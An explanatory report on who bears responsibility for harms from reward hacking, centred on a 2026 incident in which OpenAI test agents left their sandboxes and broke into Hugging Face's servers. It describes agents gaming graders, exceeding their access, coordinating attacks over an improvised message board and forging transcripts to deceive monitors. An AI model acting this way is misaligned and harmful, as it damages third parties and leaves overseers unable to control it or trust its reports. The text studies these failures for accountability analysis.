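# Responsibility for harms caused by reward hacking in trained AI systems

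## Reward hacking, the parties involved and the senses of responsibility

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system that learns by trial and error gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task the score should measure. Early cases harmed nobody. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test. No human had directed them to break in. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers all ask who is responsible for such harm, but they often mean different things by "responsible".

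### Rewards, graders and a boat race

Developers train many current AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt (the score is called the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another AI model or a person.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round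 the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. People at OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race when they added the game to an internal benchmark.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking formally. It compares a proxy reward, which the designers write down, with a true reward, which expresses what they want. Let J(π) be the average total reward earned by a policy, or way of behaving, π. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′). Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. Cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2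 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better job lower.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the robot may behave in any way, including randomly, two reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. It would then be hard to fault a developer merely for using a hackable reward. The result is conservative, since a reward counts as hackable if a harmful route exists, whether or not training will find it.

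### Neighbouring failures

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as a hack if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. In one of their tasks, a model had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code, found that it checked only the format of the answer, and invented a summary.

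A model that reads a real article and misunderstands it has made an honest error, but the score alone cannot always distinguish such an error from bluffing. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with rewards for verdicts that nobody checks, such as "this program is correct". A model that overlooks a bug gets the same reward as one that bluffs. In one of their logic tasks, however, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity still gave the right answer after training had taught the model to give the wrong one, which suggests bluffing rather than ignorance.

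Obeying a harmful instruction fails the first part of the test. If a user tells an agent to break into a rival's server and it does, the user intended the act, so the inquiry begins with the user. Pursuing a goal unrelated to the task fails the second part, because the score does not reward it. One incident can contain several of these failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that began by cheating on their tests and later stopped reasoning about their tasks at all. Not every shortcut is a hack. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that developers sometimes want hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate them from hacks during training.

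Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training and call exploits after training "specification gaming", while others use "reward hacking" for both. The broader meaning is better suited to questions of responsibility, because the harm often occurs after the training that encouraged it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the model trained with reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent.

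### What a cheat is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a reward comes to favour cheating. Suppose a task is impossible. A cheat would fool the grader with probability *p* and earn 1 point. Independently of that, a monitor catches the cheat with probability *q*, cancels the point and deducts a penalty *c*. On average the cheat is worth

p(1 − q) − qc.

With p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and c = 0, the expected score for cheating is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while an honest failure scores 0. Over many attempts, training therefore makes cheating more likely. If the developer gives a reward of 0.2 for truthfully reporting that the task cannot be done, honest reporting scores higher than cheating.

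| Setting | Cheating | Honest failure | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, q = 0.5, c = 0 | 0.15 | 0 | cheating |
| Same, but a truthful report earns 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | honesty |
| Same as the first row, but c = 1 | −0.35 | 0 | honesty |
| Same as the first row, but q = 0.9 | 0.03 | 0 | cheating |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.5, c = 0, a truthful report earns 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | cheating |

Better detection without a penalty reduces the advantage of cheating but does not eliminate it. A reward that was adequate for a weak system can become inadequate once the system gets better at cheating.

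Human choices largely determine every value here except *p*, and they partly determine *p* too, since closing a hole in the grader lowers it. The developer decides how closely to monitor, what to deduct and whether to reward an honest report. It also picks the tasks but doesn't fully control them. OpenAI's technical report says that faulty infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to keep every training task solvable at OpenAI's scale.

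Experiments with real models support this arithmetic. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating on programming problems, a cheat that passed the tests kept a reward of at least 0.56 after penalties, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. When no honest solution could pass the visible tests, cheating still earned the most reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that raising the penalty for detected hacks reduced one small open model's hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of programming problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another.

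Rewarding an agent for honest failure can also teach it to stop attempting the task. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could either solve a maze for 1 point or walk to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. Under standard training, when the safe square was worth 0.4 points, the agent soon walked there every time and stopped solving mazes. When it was worth 0.1, the agent hardly ever went there. Arora and colleagues then changed the training objective so that the pressure to solve tasks did not fade. On competition mathematics, their most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, and correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

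A comparison of averages is therefore only a guide. Bottman and Oblomkov found that two rewards with the same expected payoff at the start could produce an honest model in one case and a bluffing one in the other. They also found that very large rewards for reporting bugs led two models to call about half of all correct programs buggy. A developer who sets 0.2 for an honest report still has to check what the training produces. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely, which amounts to raising the value of honest failure in the table.

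### Who decides and who knows

The *developer* trains the system and chooses its rewards, including what the grader checks and which behaviour loses points. It also holds the training records, but may not have read them. OpenAI did not discover that cheating had risen during the training runs behind the models involved until it went back through its records after the July incident. In one case, an agent had broken into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program into its answer and received a positive reward.

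An *evaluator* tests the system or builds the tests, and may work inside or outside the developer. Evaluators choose the tasks, how isolated the test machines are and often which safeguards to switch off. They are well placed to know the test's flaws. An outside evaluator's knowledge of the system depends on its access. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the July intrusion under an agreement with OpenAI that limited its investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

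The *deployer* uses the trained system in its own work or product. It decides what to ask of the system, what the system is allowed to access and whether a person checks the result. It usually knows its own business well but very little about the rewards used in training, so it depends on the system's reports, which are a weak source of information. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave current models programming tasks that had no honest solution. Across three of the models, only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27 percent) included a clear explanation of the conflict to the user. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about dilemmas in words, but it cheated on 86 percent of the impossible tasks, so a deployer who relied on its answers would have been wrongly reassured. Deployers do have some influence, since putting the models under more pressure raised the odds of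 cheating by roughly three quarters, though with a wide margin of error.

The *injured third party* did not choose the reward, the test or the use, and may not know the system exists until it causes damage. One company can fill several of these roles. In July 2026, OpenAI was both developer and evaluator, running a test that others had created, and Hugging Face was the injured party.

### Five senses of "responsible"

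The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for his ship because of his post, and responsible for its loss because his drinking caused it. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses Hart distinguished: role, cause, liability and capacity (the ability to understand and control what one does). Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted these senses to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They assume that people have capacity, list legal liability and moral responsibility separately, and divide moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome and being liable to moral sanction for it. The Edinburgh Declaration of 2023, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, adds the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. Five senses matter most for reward hacking.

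*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A reward function that rewards cheating, a system able to cheat and unguarded access to the outside world could form such a set, and each would count as a cause.

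*Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues add that a fair assignment must be achievable and must not clash with the holder's other duties. An engineer who must both ship on a fixed date and guarantee safety may have a role that nobody could fulfil.

*Moral blame* usually requires control over what happened and knowledge of it, or at least a fair chance to have known. When a system has learned its behaviour in training, the people involved may lack both, leaving no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

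*Legal liability* is exposure to a legal sanction, such as an order to pay compensation. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible, or answerable for another's wrong, without having helped cause it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some authors treat accountability as part of moral responsibility. Separating the two is useful because a company can owe an explanation for a decision that turns out to have been reasonable.

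Only some of these senses of responsibility apply to the AI system. Porter and colleagues hold that it can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have duties or bear blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) stress that developers do not fully control systems that work out for themselves how to reach a goal. But they insist that calling such a system an agent does not shift any moral responsibility away from people.

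Different parties can be responsible in different senses, as a hypothetical case shows. A food wholesaler uses an agent to copy allergen information from suppliers' files. One file is empty, so the agent makes up an entry listing no nuts, and a diner at a café falls ill. During training, the developer's grader had checked only that every entry was complete and well formatted, and an outside evaluator had tested the agent only on intact files. The agent and the reward both caused the illness. The wholesaler's food-safety manager had the duty to compare entries with the originals, but was never told that the agent could invent them. An engineer at the developer is most to blame morally, having seen the grader reward invented entries and done nothing about it. The wholesaler may owe the diner compensation even if its own staff took care, and the developer's directors may have to explain the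 grader to a regulator. If the engineer had never looked at those training records, the causes, the manager's duty and the diner's claim against the wholesaler would be the same, but it would be much less clear whom to blame.

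## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: tracing harm to a reward

The flaw in the grader that led to the illness was obvious in the invented allergen case, but real incidents are harder to trace. Two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the models' training, the test and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their text. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's report is the only account of that.

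### Warnings from May to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether an AI model can break into software. Each task gives the agent a known weakness in a program, which it must use to retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag". The instructions allowed only that weakness and warned that any other route would fail. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally, and many shared one login for it.

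Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

According to OpenAI, agents first left a file in Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, but failed and left a stray file behind. On 12 May, an agent that needed an unavailable protein database left a deliberate note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory became a message board. On 13 May, another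 agent looking for the same file tried to get it from Hugging Face with a user's access token that was already public.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used leaked tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode with the July attack.

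On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool detected a scan of the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, withdrew the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. The incident response leaders still did not realise that there was a message board or what the messages meant. OpenAI restarted its cyber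 tests on 7 July with a rebuilt Artifactory. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Whether missing them was negligent depends on what a reasonable developer would have done.

### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and many had enough computing budget to run for days. One had an impossible task, because the program it was attacking discarded the output of the bug it had to use. It found other agents using the same Artifactory and posted a request for help in a folder name. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

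OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which would mean about 270 tasks or more. That is more than the 198 unsolved tasks, so if the estimate is right, models must have got some of their correct answers in other ways.

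Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could compute the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed that the grader would also check a transcript of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong method. ("Belief" and "motive" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts.) They had got this idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI's grader didn't check transcripts, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the computed flag.

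Hundreds of agents therefore worked to deceive a check that did not exist. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to forge transcripts or interfere with the grader. The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs that would show how the grader worked.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. By late afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. They also broke into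 a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched parts of the attack from there.

About 700 agents took part. A large share stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Many agents recognised in their chain of thought that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Another decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

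Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the investigation found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which connected the two cases. OpenAI began shutting down the tests and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Four days later, it stopped all training and use of the main research model.

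### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records and found a case in which an agent had copied the reference program and earned a positive reward. The agent's task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that held the original, and used that flaw to access the program.

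Another agent had to publish a post with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025 on a social media site that OpenAI had set up for the task. The site offered no way to set that time. After exploring its environment widely, the agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It used them to give itself the same control and changed the post's time. This too earned a positive reward. The grader may have measured the outcome correctly, since the post did show the required time, but it rewarded a forbidden method on a task that had no permitted solution.

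Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was less dramatic and consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. During one of the training runs behind the main research model, however, agents became increasingly likely to probe parts of their environment that were out of bounds, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common throughout one such run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that should have stayed separate, increased sharply. The main model was also being trained while agents could use Artifactory as a message board and to reach the internet.

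### Looking for answers or studying the grader

The two reports differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, allowing several motives for each agent. The model found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent.

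The researchers did not check these classifications in detail. They note that the two motives are often hard to separate, since an agent might want a transcript for what it reveals about the grader. OpenAI's account is also consistent with both motives, because it describes agents altering their records to hide their cheating from the grader.

Each motive suggests a different flaw. An agent that steals a solution resembles the one that copied the hidden library, and the obvious remedy is to keep answers out of reach or stop rewarding copies. But the agents in July could already compute every flag. If they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the grader, locking away the solutions would not have stopped them. The fault would then lie in training that taught agents to try to fool the grader when they could not do the task. A stricter grader might have given them more reason to study it.

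### Three tests of cause

A flawed reward and a harm can occur together without one having caused the other. Three tests help to tell.

- The *reinforcement test* asks whether training rewarded the behaviour, or something very similar, and so made it more common.
- The *corrected-grader test* asks whether the harm would still have happened if the grader had lacked the flaw and everything else had stayed the same.
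- The *score test* asks whether the behaviour raised the score or was a plausible attempt to raise it.

The answers can differ. A model may cheat because its instructions mention a grader, even though training never rewarded cheating. A habit that training rewarded can also continue in settings where it is no longer rewarded. The corrected-grader test addresses cause most directly but is the hardest to carry out.

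| Behaviour | Did training reinforce it? | Would a corrected training grader have discouraged it? | Did it serve the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the hidden library | Yes | Yes, by rejecting exact copies | Yes |
| Changing the post's time | Yes | Only by checking how the time had changed | Yes |
| Improvised messages between agents | Yes, according to OpenAI | Unknown | Often |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Similar conduct, but no known case of this | Unknown | Mostly |

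There is good evidence that training rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds to complete a task. The evidence that it rewarded attacks on outside companies is weaker, because OpenAI has published no case in which such an attack earned reward. The closest precedents are from May, when agents used leaked Hugging Face tokens, but OpenAI does not say how those attempts scored.

The rise in probing does not by itself prove that reward drove it. Models also become more capable during training, and may find more openings because they are better at looking. OpenAI's chart of the rise covers only part of one training run. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the average reward for attempts that went out of bounds with the average for other attempts at the same tasks, but OpenAI has not published that comparison.

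The July grader was flawed because it would have accepted a computed flag. Correcting it would have meant adding a check that the agents already believed existed, so they would have had the same reason to attack. They might have done less damage if they had known how lax the grader was, because they could have submitted their computed flags and finished. The flaw therefore probably did not cause the intrusion.

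That leaves the graders in training. The ideal experiment would train two copies of the model, one with the original rewards and one with corrected rewards, and put both through the same test many times. Let *p* be the share of runs that end in a break-in after training with the flawed rewards, and *r* the share after training with the corrected ones. If the flaw never prevents a break-in, the proportion of break-ins that it causes is

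(p − r) / p.

With invented values of p = 0.20 and r = 0.05, the result is 0.75, so three-quarters of the break-ins would be due to the flawed rewards, though nobody could tell which ones.

Both values are unknown for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI has published no such comparison, and it told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model and restricted access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also joined the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol is not a substitute for a model with corrected rewards, because it comes from the same developer as the main research model and may have learned from some of the same flawed tasks.

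The 93 percent figure compares solved tasks with unsolved ones, and the agents working on both had been through the same training. It is therefore good evidence that impossible tasks set off the search for cheats, but it too can't be used to determine how the agents would have handled those tasks after training with better rewards.

**Score.** Nearly all of the 100 sampled agents were looking for something that could help them pass. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the grader, but a failed attempt to raise the score still counts under this test.

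Agents that gave up their own chance of passing are harder to classify. Some volunteered to crash their own target programs, or ended their runs early, so that other agents could learn from the result. Many of these had already seen the computed flag and called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to spot it in their transcripts and fail them. One agent with a large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It was still working towards a passing score, but for other agents.

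The agents also held back on ethical grounds at times, though Wijk and colleagues found that this was rare. One agent, which could use an email account, proposed asking the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, or manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied.

### Rival causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents off course. It does not list the rewards as a cause, although it discusses them at length elsewhere in its report. Weak isolation and the disabled safeguards also contributed.

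The agents got out of the sandbox through undiscovered vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Without that route, they could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they had learned in training. Artifactory also let agents in separate sandboxes see traces of one another's activity. But the vulnerabilities don't explain why the agents tried to get out, since a model with no tendency to probe its surroundings would not have exploited them.

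The evidence for blaming the missing safeguards comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. It tested how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the standing instructions and surrounding software that its products use. OpenAI reports that these could reduce the tendency by a factor of more than 100. The result shows that such measures can suppress the behaviour, at least in the models OpenAI tested, which it does not name. Training may still have helped produce the behaviour.

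With the hundredfold reduction, the formula above would attribute 99 percent of such attempts to the missing safeguards. Adding the invented 75 percent for the flawed rewards gives 174 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because a harm that needs several conditions at once may be prevented by removing any one of them. Porter and colleagues' test of cause also allows for several causes at once. So even if safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, the flawed rewards could still be a cause of it.

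Making each agent less likely to attack is also less reassuring when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If the number of attackers fell from 700 to seven, one of the seven might still find a way in and tell the rest. OpenAI says a separate safeguard, the system it now uses to monitor models' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Very long runs gave the agents more time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use it, and some budgets were far larger than those in its public products. But an agent that solves its task doesn't need the extra time, so run length matters most when the task has no honest solution.

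Individual discoveries became a mass attack because agents messaged each other. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent joined in. Agents shared access tokens and working exploits. One coordinator, which focused mainly on fooling the grader, sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

This cause is also linked to the rewards. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to collaborate and to persist, and it found that training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels when the official collaboration tool was switched off. Some of the rewards behind the intrusion may therefore have worked as intended and still produced dangerous behaviour once an agent faced an impossible task and a gap in its isolation. Correcting the faulty graders would not have removed that part of the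 cause.

### Falsified records

Much of this evidence comes from transcripts, and the agents had learned to falsify parts of them. Normally, a transcript records each command an agent issues, along with the output. Agents on the message board developed ways to intercept this process, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another or returned made-up output. In one trial, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

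Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such forgery in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. All these cases were small and obvious tests. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases they knew about, and a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity for other reasons, such as technical resets.

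OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Yet the outside researchers found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use logs separate from those transcripts, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers say that they do.

The forgeries cast the most doubt on claims about exactly which commands an agent ran. The intrusion itself has independent support, since Hugging Face investigated its own systems and recognised credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Evidence about motive comes mostly from the chain of thought, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had manipulated it to fool the grader.

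Another weakness in the evidence about motive is that the researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Figures such as 97 out of 100 are therefore only rough guides to the agents' motives.

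Forgery also complicates the corrected-grader test, because a grader that reads transcripts is an improvement only if agents cannot rewrite them. Some agents aimed to use forgery to make a computed flag look like an honest success. If a developer trained models with a grader that accepted forged transcripts, the forgeries would earn reward, and training would make forgery more common.

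## Whether anyone can be blamed for behaviour nobody chose

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. People chose the rewards, the tasks and the isolation, but the agents came up with the attack themselves. A complete account of the causes would not settle whether any person deserves moral blame. According to a well-known philosophical argument, nobody does in cases like this.

### The responsibility gap

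Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In his opening example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns their house down is responsible, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner could not have expected it. Matthias sees an operating manual as a transfer of control to the operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who can predict its behaviour is responsible for using it.

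Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower uses reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer can point out that nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay, because the lift has been adjusting its own settings to the building's traffic. The manufacturer also cannot simply remove such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

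The full argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody foresees or controls what a learning system does in a particular case.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a system does harm, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. His argument is stronger as a claim about moral blame, because the law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault. He thinks society will have to deal with the responsibility gap, because giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

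Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stricter conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what they programmed. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed in the wrong place, but this weapon picks its own targets. Blaming the aircraft itself would make sense only if someone could punish it, Sparrow argues, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

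Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. Their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects the same to be true of machines for the foreseeable future. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) deals with everyday robots instead of weapons. Danaher cites psychological experiments suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want the punishment to match the guilt. If robots cause more of the harm, and neither they nor their makers deserve punishment, that desire has no proper target. Insurance or strict liability can compensate the victims but cannot supply a culprit, and Danaher worries that people will find a scapegoat. He also argues that people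 deserve retribution only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

### What someone has to foresee

Blame rarely requires predicting the exact harm. A landlord who ignores a rotten staircase is to blame if a tenant falls, even if he didn't know which tenant would fall or when. Similarly, someone could be to blame for an agent uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face early on 11 July, though nobody could have predicted that specific event.

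Matthias anticipates part of this reply. A manufacturer might know that 97 percent of its lifts run close to their best performance, but he argues that such a figure is no guarantee against errors and so cannot settle who is responsible. Yet a developer deciding whether to launch a test doesn't need a guarantee. It needs to know how likely a harm is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out of its sandbox, independently of the others. If the developer launches *n* agents, the chance of at least one breakout is

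1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If each agent independently has a 0.01 percent chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents will do so is about 95 percent. The developer can therefore expect a breakout, even though it cannot say which agent will be responsible.

A person may also have had control earlier. The drunken captain in Hart's story may have been unable to steer when his ship was lost, but he could have stopped drinking. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following blame for a later event back to an earlier choice. With reward hacking, the earlier choices include the design of the grader and the limits on what the agent can access. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different matter, even though a developer's choice of reward is the same kind of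 earlier decision.

Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the danger when making that choice. Three versions of an invented case illustrate this condition. A developer trains an agent to resolve clashes in hospital appointment books. The agent is supposed to contact patients and find new times, and it earns more reward when fewer clashes remain. After its release, a patient misses a cancer scan because the appointment has disappeared.

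- *A known flaw.* The grader only counts clashes. An engineer sees in the training records that agents delete appointments and get full marks. The project lead reads the engineer's report but keeps the grader, because a fix would delay the launch.
- *An unknown flaw of a known kind.* The grader is the same, but nobody has looked at the records. Specialists know that agents may hide a problem when the grader only checks whether it is visible. A morning's reading would have revealed the deletions.
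- *A new kind of flaw.* The grader rejects deletions, and the team has searched hard for loopholes. But agents at different hospitals learn to move clashing appointments into one another's books just before grading, so that each book looks clean when its turn comes. One appointment gets lost on the way. Nobody has seen agents do this before.

The project lead who kept the known flaw deserves blame, perhaps even by Danaher's standard, because knowingly leaving a danger in place is reckless. This is true even though the lead could not have known which patient would be harmed. The team that never read its records was careless, because it could easily have learned what it did not know. The team that faced a new kind of flaw may deserve no blame, and the responsibility-gap argument seems right in that case.

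A critic could object that even the new flaw belongs to a known kind, because specialists know that agents find unexpected ways to raise their scores. The more broadly a flaw is described, the easier it is to call foreseeable. Danaher rejects the broadest description because he considers it unfair to call people reckless merely for building a highly autonomous machine that might do harm.

A more useful test is whether the description would have given someone a reason to act differently. A developer who had read that "agents may delete appointments" could have checked for exactly that. The vaguer "agents may do something unexpected" doesn't help anyone fix the grader, but it is a reason to keep backups and have a person confirm every cancelled scan. A developer that neglected those precautions could deserve blame for that, even though the flaw in the grader was new.

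The July intrusion became more foreseeable as warnings accumulated. By the end of June, OpenAI staff had seen enough that another escape was a known kind of danger. It is harder to say who knew enough to deserve blame, because different people had seen different warnings. Legal negligence is a related question with its own tests.

Changes in the technology since 2004 also weaken the claim that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while they work and networks whose contents nobody can inspect. Developers usually finish training today's language models before deploying them, so they can test the finished system. A model's chain of thought also partly shows reviewers how it approaches a task. But agents that run for days can pick up new methods without retraining. In July, such agents learned from one another's messages how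 to forge records, which no test of a single agent would have shown.

### Carelessness and responsibility accepted in advance

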